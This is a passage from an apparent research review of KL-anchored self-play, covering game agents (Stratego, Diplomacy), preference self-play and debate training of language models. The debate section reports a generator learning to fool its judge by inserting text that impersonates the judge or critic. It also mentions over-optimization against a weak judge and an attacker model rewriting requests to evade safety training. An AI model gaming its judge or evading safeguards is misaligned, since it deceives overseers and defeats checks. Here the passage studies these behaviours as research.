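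The comparison is harder to interpret with neural networks. Sokota and colleagues tested two larger games, versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves, and estimated exploitability by training an opponent against each finished agent for 10 million steps. Magnetic mirror descent was clearly less exploitable than PPO, whose exploitability didn't reliably fall with training. But the researchers had tuned β and the step size for their own method and left PPO at its default settings.

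Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran the fairer test in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games with millions of decision points, and carried out 7,000 training runs over 350 combinations of settings. With proper tuning, PPO was in the leading group with magnetic mirror descent. R-NaD, which repeatedly replaces its reference, did not outperform this group, and neither did methods based on CFR or on best responses to past opponents.

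PPO's usual entropy bonus is an anchor to the uniform policy, and its clipping is a proximal term, so a tuned PPO has both of the restraints in magnetic mirror descent. Their strength seems to matter more than which algorithm supplies them. Rudolph and colleagues note that the settings that had worked for magnetic mirror descent use more entropy regularization than is usual in single-agent training, and suggest that earlier researchers may have missed these settings for that reason. If the same holds for language models, an anchor strength tuned on a model trained alone will often be too weak for self-play.

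### Stratego, from DeepNash to Ataraxos

Stratego is far too large to compute exploitability exactly, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which gives more than 10³³ possible configurations. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the game from scratch with R-NaD and used no search. The paper reports that DeepNash converged empirically to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but in a game this large the evidence has to come mainly from playing strength. DeepNash beat eight existing programs and won 42 of 50 counted games against people on the Gravon website.

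Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, dispute how much those 50 games prove. By 2022 most players had left Gravon, and the remaining opponents were far below the top level. They also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met. The critics are a competing team. They asked for a direct match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

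The competing program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. He knew it would not adapt to him and had three weeks to find a flaw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Its training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, and used about a thirtieth as many games.

Ataraxos anchors its moves to a random policy that picks a movable piece uniformly, then one of that piece's legal moves uniformly. Several restraints limit each update, including clipping and a KL penalty toward the policy that generated the data. The anchor strength and the update size both start high and fall together, following the theory that the largest safe step shrinks with β. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues found that weakening the anchor too slowly held back the program's play. Weakening it too fast brought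 quick early gains, so judging schedules by early win rate alone would favor this mistake. After those gains, the policy lost its randomness, improved little and often became easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also searches before each move. It simulates continuations with its own network playing both sides, then makes one magnetic mirror descent update for the current position. Removing the weak penalty toward the random policy lowered the program's Elo rating from 2,218 to 2,174, with overlapping confidence intervals. Removing the penalty toward the trained network lowered it to 1,733, far below the 2,095 that the network achieved with no search at all. Without that penalty, the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents don't share. Any model that optimizes hard against a copy of itself could overfit to its own quirks in the same way.

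More recently, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, succeeded with a simpler method. They trained a program to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, by plain policy-gradient self-play, rewarding only wins and losses. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These wins don't establish that its play has converged, because an opponent trained to exploit it may still find a weakness that people miss. Straka and colleagues also found that a running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. For Ataraxos, averaging gave similar or better strength and less variation between runs. Averaging would help in this way if the latest policy kept fluctuating around a better one, although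 sampling noise could cause that as easily as cycling in the game.

### A fixed reference or a moving one

Holeček and Lisý compared fixed-reference magnetic mirror descent with R-NaD in 2026 while testing NashDreamer, a system that learns a simulator of the game (a "world model") and trains the players partly inside it. In the small games, magnetic mirror descent converged faster. For two larger ones, the card-bidding game Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship, they estimated how much the two players together could gain by switching to better strategies. Lower numbers are better:

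| Training method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Magnetic mirror descent with world model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD with world model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

R-NaD was much harder to exploit than magnetic mirror descent in Goofspiel and somewhat easier in Battleship. In Goofspiel, magnetic mirror descent barely improved over the last third of training (from 0.74 to 0.73), while R-NaD was still improving. A fixed reference would produce such a plateau by holding the players at a biased equilibrium. But Holeček and Lisý used the same settings for magnetic mirror descent in every game, so a weaker anchor might have done better. The figures are also only lower bounds on exploitability, because the opponents used to measure it were trained for a limited time. The theoretical advantage of a moving reference is therefore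 real in at least one game, but it isn't a reason to prefer R-NaD everywhere.

### Diplomacy and the human anchor

All the games so far have two players with opposed interests. The Ataraxos team also applied its method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and reached average scores between 24.4 and 24.9 out of 25, but every player was a copy of the same program, so the players automatically shared conventions. The Diplomacy experiments test what happens when players don't share conventions.

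In Diplomacy, seven players use armies and fleets to compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence, so progress usually depends on temporary alliances. In the "no-press" version used here, players can't send messages and can signal their intentions only through their orders. If nobody wins, a common rule scores each player by the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Equally skilled players average one-seventh, or 14.3%. The scores always add up to 1, but two players can both gain at a third's expense, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply.

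Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a search method called piKL, whose reference ρ is a network trained to imitate human players. On each turn it works as follows:

1. The imitation network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders.
2. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates the score that each combination of actions would lead to.
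3. The simulated players repeatedly choose actions and update Q(a), the average value of action a against the others' choices so far. Each player's policy is proportional to exp{[Q(a) + β·log ρ(a)]/(κ + β)}, where κ is a temperature that falls as the search continues.
4. The program plays from the average of its policies over the search.

When κ reaches zero, the formula in step 3 becomes ρ(a)·exp(Q(a)/β), the anchored best response. No network learns during this process, and the players adjust to one another only within the search for a single turn.

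With β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much as that network against six copies of it. With β = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and about 6% in predicting human orders, so a mild anchor improved play. The advantage was small in a mixed pool of eight programs, at 32.9% against 31.3% for the best search without an anchor, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Even that search chose only among the 30 actions proposed by the imitation network, so human data shaped its play too, and the comparison probably understates what that data contributes.

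### Self-play with the anchor in place

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the anchor during training. Its method, RL-DiL-piKL, runs a piKL search on every turn of self-play and trains the policy and value networks on the results. The human reference stays fixed throughout. Because people differ in how closely they follow habit, the search replaces the single β with a range of values, and each simulated player draws its β at random from that range at every step of the search.

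Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low drew its anchor strength β from 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High from 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose one action is worth one percentage point of score more than another. This advantage multiplies the action's odds by only 1.1 when β is 0.1, and by 2.7 when β is 0.01. When β is 0.0001, the agent chooses the better action almost every time, unless the human network gives it an extremely low probability.

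During games, both agents modelled every player with four values of β between 0.0001 and 0.1, but chose their own orders with β = 0.0001. On the first turn, they used stronger anchors to vary their openings and keep them human-like. The human anchor therefore influenced the agents mainly through their predictions of other players' moves, whereas the usual KL penalty on a language model constrains the deployed model itself.

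The comparison agents used human play in different ways:

| Agent | Role of human play in training | Score in a pool of programs | Score against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Fixed anchor, β of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Fixed anchor, β of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point; network proposing actions in self-play not updated | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Opponents that always imitate humans | 18% | 23% |
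| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

DNVI is the most useful comparison for language models, which also start training at their reference. It began as an imitation of human players, but without an anchor it drifted away from human play during training and ended up barely stronger in this pool than DORA, which had learned from scratch. The anchored Diplodocus-High became much stronger while remaining good at predicting human moves.

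The scores against programs should be discounted somewhat, since five of the eight programs in the pool also used piKL with a human anchor. The tournament against people avoids this problem. It had 200 games, each with six humans and one agent whose identity they didn't know, and each of the four agents tested played 50. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA thirty-second. The agents' scores have standard errors of three to four points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is convincing but its lead over BRBot is not. The tournament also doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

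### Why a human anchor helps

The self-play method behind DORA had already reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, also without human data, so DORA's weakness was not a general failure of self-play. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected result whatever the opponent does. With seven players there are many equilibria, and a strategy from one may work badly among people who play another. Bakhtin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two equally well-trained self-play agents can each look very weak when surrounded by copies of the other.

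This is the coordination problem from the theory of anchored equilibria, with human conventions in place of convention A. An order to support a neighbour's unit works as an offer of alliance only if the neighbour reads it that way. The human reference gives the learners a shared starting point for such signals, and the penalty discourages them from replacing these signals with private ones. Anchoring also affects what the agent learns about a position's value, because the simulated games continue roughly as human games would.

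Three expert players reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. One said that DORA, as Turkey, repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and thought it failed to allow for human vindictiveness. Another complained that DORA attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. For example, one expert called Diplodocus-Low's overall play exceptional and another called it very weak.

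BRBot shows that training against imitations of people isn't enough if the imitations never learn. It trained against six fixed copies of the human model, so it learned to exploit errors that real players make less often. Diplodocus trained against opponents that were human-like but also responded to incentives. Bakhtin and colleagues credit much of its success to this difference. They also prove that the search's current policies, not just their average, converge in two-player zero-sum games even when each player sees only sampled actions. They have no such proof for seven players, so the evidence that the method works in Diplomacy is empirical.

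### A language model learns the game

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) taught a language model to play no-press Diplomacy. A player can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, so there are far too many combinations to list. Instead, DipLLM reads a description of the board and writes one unit's order at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen.

Xu and colleagues created the training data by having DipNet, an older imitation network, play the game and using a piKL search anchored to DipNet to estimate the value of its actions. They then fine-tuned the language model to match the resulting anchored policy. In matches of one agent against six copies of another, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, Meta's earlier Diplomacy agent, and 1.8% for DipNet. None of the agents used search in these games. Based on Cicero's use of graphics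 processors, Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much game data as Cicero.

Fine-tuning and choosing orders unit by unit both improved DipLLM's score. Against six copies of DipNet, the language model scored 9.9% when it chose orders unit by unit without fine-tuning, 0.8% when fine-tuned to write all its orders at once, and 29.4% when fine-tuned to choose them unit by unit. So a language model can learn an anchored policy for a complicated game from fairly little data. But DipLLM learned from another program's search, and no opponent adapted to it during training, so it is not an example of language models learning against each other. Xu and colleagues leave training on the model's own self-play to future work.

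The agents that learned through self-play had advantages that language models lack. Ataraxos played 163 million games and made 8.6 million updates to its move network. Since weakly anchored play converges slowly even in matching pennies, a language-model run of a few hundred updates could stop long before play settles. The piKL search considers at most 30 actions per player, while a negotiating language model can word its next message in practically unlimited ways. Convergence in these games makes convergence in debate or negotiation more plausible, but it doesn't show how long it would take.

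The Diplomacy experiments also provide almost no evidence about collusion. Alliances in the game resemble cartels in that some players cooperate at others' expense, and fear of retaliation may hold them together. But the experiments measured scores and how well human moves were predicted, not why alliances last. To find out, researchers could copy a game in progress, force one ally to betray the other and see whether the betrayer gains, much as Tran and Yu did with price cuts.

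## Language-model training runs that vary the penalty

Without its human anchor, a Diplomacy agent played worse among people, but its training did not break down, whereas language-model training sometimes does. The simplest comparisons use a model that learns alone. They help separate out the benefits of a KL penalty that have nothing to do with other players, but they provide no evidence about cycling or collusion.

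### One learner, with and without the penalty

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained two base models, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters, on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, without using human-written solutions. They tested the KL penalty on the smaller model. Without the penalty, the model's entropy collapsed (it became almost certain of each next token), and its reward then crashed. With the penalty, entropy did not collapse and the reward kept rising.

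The KL penalty was tiny, with β = 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 2. The researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps. If rewards are fixed and each round of training runs to completion, K such rounds produce the same policy as one round with the original reference and a penalty coefficient of β/K. A penalty this weak has almost no influence on where training should end up.

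The penalty seems to have helped for numerical reasons. One program generates the model's replies and another computes the updates, and rounding errors give them slightly different probabilities for the same token. Without the penalty, this gap grew until training failed. The researchers also tested a correction to the probability ratio used in the updates. Training collapsed within about 800 steps without the correction and remained stable with it. The crash is therefore good evidence that a small penalty can stabilize a fragile training system, but weak evidence that models need an anchor in general.

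The same project later succeeded without a penalty. After the first stage of training, the researchers collected the model's shortest correct solutions, trimmed them, and fine-tuned the original base model on them. They then resumed reinforcement learning without the penalty, because they expected it to restrict exploration. Training of the trillion-parameter model stayed stable, and its accuracy rose from 88.1% to 92.5% on the 2026 AIME competition and from 63.8% to 72.7% on the harder IMOAnswerBench. The researchers also changed how the loss weights long replies, so the gains can't be attributed to dropping the penalty alone. But the run confirms, at a very large scale, the earlier finding from DAPO and Olmo 3 that a model learning alone from checked answers can do well with no anchor.

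*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stabilized a more fragile kind of training, also without a KL penalty. With no answer key, the model answered each problem many times and earned a reward whenever an answer agreed with the majority. The reward therefore depends on the model's own behaviour, much as in a coordination game, and a wrong answer that the model always gives counts as correct.

With this reward, an existing method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 61.5% to 79.2%, but the score fell to 47.5% by the end of training. Sampling more answers per problem delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Bai and colleagues added a second copy of the model whose parameters are a moving average of the learner's. If the average moves 1% of the way toward the learner after each update, the copy takes about 69 updates to absorb half of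 a change in the learner. This slow copy supplies a quarter of the answers in each vote. The copy and a filter that discards unusually overconfident answers together kept the final score at 79.75%.

*M-GRPO* calls its method "momentum-anchored" in its subtitle, but it uses the slow copy to stabilize the reward rather than the policy. It doesn't penalize the learner for moving away from the copy. The same idea could help when the reward depends on another learner, because an opponent that changes slowly is easier to adapt to. Like a trailing reference, though, a slow copy eventually follows the learner, however far it moves.

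### When the coded penalty is a different penalty

Shah and colleagues, whose analysis of KL estimators came up earlier, also trained models with each version of the penalty. They compared two ways to estimate the divergence from a sampled token. One is the log-ratio log(π/ρ). The other is r − 1 − log r, where r = ρ/π. Both have the same average, but their effect depends on where the programmer puts them:

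| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/ρ) | Correct gradient; stable | Zero gradient on average; sometimes unstable |
| r − 1 − log r | Biased gradient; partial or complete collapse | Biased gradient; stable |

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting the log-ratio in the loss made Llama's training unstable at three of the four values of β, probably because it added noise. Of the two stable versions, the one with the correct gradient produced better models. At β = 0.05, it raised Qwen's scores relative to the other version's by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training material.

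GRPO uses the version in the bottom right of the table. Shah and colleagues show that it amounts to penalizing the *forward* KL divergence, KL(ρ‖π), at each token. The theory of anchored players assumes the *reverse* divergence, KL(π‖ρ). With a forward penalty and a choice that takes only one token, the best policy for a single learner is

π(a) = β · ρ(a) / (c − q(a))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the earlier negotiator, whose reference accepts 80% of the time, a reverse penalty with β = 0.1 leaves accepting with a probability of 0.02% when the counterpart always gives way, whereas a forward penalty leaves it with 7.8%. The forward penalty strongly discourages a model from abandoning anything its reference does often, which may help explain why GRPO's version resists entropy collapse.

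A forward penalty gives much less protection against rare tactics than a reverse penalty. Suppose the reference uses a tactic once in a million times, the tactic earns 0.1 more reward than the alternatives, and β is 0.04. The best policy uses the tactic about once in 80,000 times under a reverse penalty and 60% of the time under a forward penalty. Under the forward penalty, once the tactic's reward advantage exceeds β, its share is roughly 1 − β/advantage, however rarely the reference uses it. The earlier threshold of β·log(1/m), where m is the tactic's reference probability, therefore doesn't apply to GRPO's usual penalty. Training still has to sample the tactic before it can reinforce it, and tactics that take many tokens are harder to analyse. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely on this penalty to keep rare behaviour rare.

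Shah and colleagues' runs also support weak anchors. In both stable versions, Qwen scored higher on the training task when β was lower. The exception was asynchronous training, in which the model learns from replies written by an older version of itself. With replies 5 to 20 updates out of date, training without a penalty became unstable, and a penalty of β = 0.005 in either stable version made it stable again. This problem may be common in games between language models, because the players keep updating while long conversations are being generated.

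### Preferences that run in a circle

Even ordinary alignment training involves self-play when the reward comes from comparing two replies. Suppose three equally large groups of readers rank replies A, B and C to the same prompt. One group ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

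The usual way to train on preferences gives each reply a score and assumes that the reply with the higher score is more likely to win. No set of scores can fit these readers, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Instead, one can have two models answer the prompt and reward each with the probability that a reader prefers its reply. The table lists the row player's reward:

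| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The two players' rewards always sum to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. It has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. A model that always gives one reply loses two-thirds of the time to a rival that always gives the reply that beats it. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players give each reply a third of the time. Without an anchor, even a model that trains against itself circles this equilibrium. If it mostly answers A, it learns to answer C, which beats A. It then moves to B, and then back to A.

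*Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2023). That method also applies a KL penalty to each player, so its target is an anchored equilibrium. If the reference in the example gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 gives them about 60%, 17% and 22%. A's probability stays about the same, but C's more than doubles because C beats A. At β = 0.01, the probabilities are 36%, 30% and 34%, close to the Nash equilibrium.

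Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (for "mirror descent"), updates the policy in two steps. It first blends the current policy with the reference:

π̃(a) ∝ πₜ(a)^(1−ηβ) · ρ(a)^(ηβ)

It then works out how often each reply would beat the blend, and raises the probability of those that do well:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ π̃(a) · exp(η · P(a beats π̃))

If the current policy gives each reply a third, and η = 1 and β = 0.1, the blend is about 36%, 34% and 30%. Magnetic mirror descent also moves the policy part of the way toward the reference, but it compares replies with the current policy instead of the blend. Because Nash-MD uses the blend for this comparison, with a fixed step size it settles at a policy that is the anchored best response to the blend, not to itself. That policy is slightly off the anchored equilibrium, and the gap vanishes as η shrinks.

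### Forward, reverse and mixed penalties in self-play

To find out which penalty works best in practice, Tang and colleagues started from SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), which has no anchor. In each iteration, the current model πₜ writes five replies to each prompt, and PairRM, a small preference model, compares them. Training then fits the new policy π so that log[π(a)/πₜ(a)] is close to η·[P(a beats πₜ) − ½]. Their method, RSPO, adds a penalty with weight λ to the training loss.

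For reverse KL, they estimate the penalty from the squared log-ratio, so the loss for each sampled reply is

(log[π(a)/πₜ(a)] − η·[P(a beats πₜ) − ½])² + λ · (log[π(a)/ρ(a)])²

The policy that minimizes it exactly is the next step of magnetic mirror descent with β = λ/η. So λ = 0.5, their usual setting for reverse KL, gives an anchor of strength 0.5 only if η is 1, and a weaker one if η is larger. The convergence theorem covers λ = 0.5 only for η up to about 1.4, although larger steps may still converge.

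Tang and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares their replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to favour long replies, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. After three iterations, the results were:

| Penalty | Mistral-7B, length-controlled win rate | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate | Llama 3 8B, average length (characters) |
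|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 38.8% | 2,066 |
| Forward KL | – | 36.6% | 1,948 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 43.7% | 2,504 |
| Both | 35.4% | 41.8% | 2,465 |

Mistral had started at 17.1%, so SPPO improved it substantially without an anchor. Reverse KL added roughly five more points for both models, although it made Llama's replies longer. Forward KL shortened replies but lowered the win rate. For Mistral, stronger forward penalties shortened replies and lowered the win rate further. Mixing the two penalties worked best for Mistral, raising the raw win rate from 31.0% to 38.3%, while reverse KL alone was better for Llama. With Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, reverse KL added only 1.3 points. Tang and colleagues tuned the penalties but ran SPPO with its default settings, so tuning may account for some of the difference.

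The reverse penalty also made replies more varied. Mistral's replies scored 0.758 for similarity to one another without a penalty and 0.691 with reverse KL. This may seem odd, because a single learner with a reverse penalty often becomes less varied as its reward improves. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference favours several kinds of reply, and that staying close to it preserves them.

Their theorem, which extends Sokota and colleagues' result, covers the reverse and mixed penalties but not forward KL, because it requires the penalty to curve at least as strongly as negative entropy. In a zero-sum game, a forward penalty still gives a unique equilibrium, and continuous learning still approaches it. But the guaranteed speed is proportional to the smallest probability the reference gives any reply, which for a language model is practically zero. GRPO's usual penalty also acts like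 forward KL and has the same weakness, so a developer who uses it in self-play can't usefully estimate from the theory how long training will take to settle.

Tang and colleagues group *Magnetic Preference Optimization* with the unanchored methods because it periodically resets the reference to the current policy. That label fits only if the resets come too quickly for play to converge between them. Otherwise, the method resembles R-NaD.

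### What happens in later iterations

Tang and colleagues also ran SPPO on Mistral for nine iterations. The model's length-controlled win rate was 26.4% after the first iteration, peaked at 29.2% after the third, and fell to 24.5% by the ninth. The average length of its replies rose at every iteration, from 1,802 to 3,402. With reverse KL, the win rate held up better.

This decline seems not to be the cycling that theory predicts without an anchor, because a cycle would at some stage bring back shorter replies, and the replies only got longer. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimization. PairRM is a small and imperfect judge, and the model increasingly learned to score well with it at the expense of quality. A KL penalty helps with this problem even when there is only one learner, so the better results with a penalty are not specific evidence for the game-theoretic explanation.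 Still, nine iterations might be too few to complete a cycle, which takes about 65 updates in the three-reply example with a step size of 1.

Self-play can also go wrong in a related method, SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), which trains a model to tell human-written replies from those of its own previous version, and so to imitate the human ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found that the model's average benchmark score fell after the second iteration. They attribute this to the loss, which depends only on the gap between the two kinds of reply. When the model's replies match the human ones, the gap disappears and the loss is the same for every setting of the parameters. Their alternative avoids this by scoring the two kinds of reply separately, and its results stayed stable.

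*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of training as a game between a policy and a reward function. The reward function is trained to separate human replies from the model's, and the policy is trained to make them indistinguishable. In practice, one language model represents both players, because the reward is the log-ratio between the new model and its predecessor. The paper's algorithm penalizes divergence from the previous policy, so it has a proximal term but no anchor to a fixed reference.

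Li and colleagues prove that after K iterations, the two players' combined gain from switching to their best strategies is at most proportional to 1/√K. They acknowledge that this guarantee covers the average of all the policies and reward functions so far, whereas developers deploy the last policy. If the players' strategies cycle, the last policy can be far from equilibrium even when the average is close to it. To deploy the average, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each conversation. Averaging the parameters, as the Ataraxos and Generals.io teams did, takes fewer resources but doesn't produce the average policy.

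Halving the bound also takes four times as many iterations, and Li and colleagues' main experiments ran for only three. Their new method mostly improved from one iteration to the next, and so did SPIN in many of their tests, which suggests that the decline in Wang and colleagues' experiments is not inevitable. But they measured improvement on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which don't measure how close the players are to equilibrium.

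### How much this supports the convergence theory

In the preference experiments, a reverse KL penalty made self-play work better for longer, which is consistent with the theory. But these experiments hardly test the theory's main prediction, that the penalty turns cycling into convergence. Testing it would require unanchored runs that cycle, and the declines researchers observed have other plausible explanations.

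Cycling may not be possible with the judge used. If the judge's preferences match a ranking of replies by a single score, the highest-scoring reply is the best answer to any opponent, and self-play moves toward it even without an anchor. A stable run with such a judge would not be evidence that the anchor prevented a cycle. Researchers would need to check how often, among replies the model actually writes, the judge prefers reply A to B, B to C and C to A.

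In all of these self-play runs, the model also plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, and both players share a reference, an anchor strength and a training schedule. Two developers training rival models would share none of these by default, and neither could freeze the other's model while updating its own. The theory covers such differences in zero-sum games, but these runs don't test them.

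Win rates against GPT-4 Turbo are a poor way to look for cycles. A policy could cycle while its win rate against a fixed opponent barely changed, or the win rate could fall steadily for unrelated reasons. Tang and colleagues used PairRM to compare finished models directly, which is closer to the game itself, and their mixed-penalty model beat SPPO's 57% of the time. Researchers could extend this comparison to every pair of checkpoints within a run. If the ninth checkpoint beat the sixth and the sixth beat the third, but the third beat the ninth, that would be direct evidence of cycling.

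## Experiments with debate and other adversarial training

In preference self-play, both players have the same job, but in debate and automated safety testing, one model writes a solution or an attack and the other replies to it. The theory predicts that such turn-taking games have one anchored equilibrium and no lasting cycle if each player can see everything that affects its reward. The player who moves last should settle before the other does.

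### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. They hoped that a judge who couldn't solve a problem could still recognize the better of two opposing arguments, so that models rewarded for winning would learn to tell the truth. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The debaters learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies and has a KL anchor built into its loss.

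In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the generator chooses which answer to defend. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both generator and critic. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debating model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. Both players reason privately before writing a response that the others see. The judge then votes eight times, and each player's reward is its share of the votes, so a generator that wins six votes earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

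The training program picks a turn at random, plays the debate up to that point, samples several alternative replies, and finishes the debate after each one. Comparing the outcomes estimates the value of each reply at that point in the transcript, given how the players currently continue, which is the same quantity that backward induction uses. In the two-turn version, roughly half of each batch trains the generator and half trains the critic, and both halves update the same weights. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep this joint training stable.

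They compared debate with a generator that faced the same judge without a critic, and with one that an answer checker rewarded directly:

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. It made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth. The correlation fell steadily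 without a critic, but in debate it stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. At a lower learning rate, the generator takes longer to learn to exploit the judge as well as to learn mathematics, and only half of each batch trained the generator. A baseline at the same lower rate would have separated the effect of debate from that of the learning rate. Slower training doesn't explain the higher peak as easily, since a slower run should reach the same peak later. But the peaks differ by only two percentage points, based on four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent evidence.

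The paper describes the training algorithm only as proprietary and does not report a KL penalty, so it's unclear whether the models were anchored. If there was an anchor, it was weak. The critic's usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. In another test, training brought accuracy back to about its usual peak even though the prompt told the generator to give wrong answers. A strong anchor would have preserved more of both behaviours, because the reference model tends to follow such prompts.

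### Playing checkpoints against each other

In self-play, the win rate may hold steady while both players are still learning, because they may be changing at the same pace. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout a run and paired each one with opponents saved at the same point, 5% of training earlier, and 5% later. Later generators did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given generator until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

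Comparing checkpoints only 5% of training apart can reveal even a long cycle. In matching pennies, each player keeps moving toward whatever beats the opponent's current policy. A slightly later row player therefore does better against a given column player at almost every point in the cycle, although neither player makes any progress overall. A long cycle in debate would likewise look like continual improvement, but in this experiment the improvement stopped. The test could still miss a cycle much shorter than 5% of training, or one so small that noise hides it.

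The critic, which moves last, was the first to stop improving. This also fits the theory, but it may be a coincidence, because finding flaws may take less practice than solving the problems.

This supports the prediction for turn-taking games but is little evidence about anchoring, because the critic's best reply in a two-turn debate doesn't depend on the generator's policy, with or without a KL penalty. Without an anchor, several replies may tie for best, but nothing makes the players cycle as they do in matching pennies. Their private reasoning doesn't change this, because each player moves only once and the critic can see everything that affects its reward.

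Real networks could still cycle if the critic forgets. The critic trains only on the kinds of solution the generator currently writes. If it lost the ability to criticize an older style, the generator could earn more reward by returning to that style. Pairing late critics with much earlier generators would test for this.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) made this wider comparison in a different game, where an attacker rewrites requests to get past a model's safety training and a defender answers them. They paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 test requests. The attacker improved at first, the defender adapted, and the contest then stabilized. If forgetting had caused a lasting cycle, late defenders would have become vulnerable to early attackers again. Wen and colleagues interpret the result as an equilibrium, but it could also mean that the attacker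 had run out of strategies it was likely to sample.

### Converging on the judge's weaknesses

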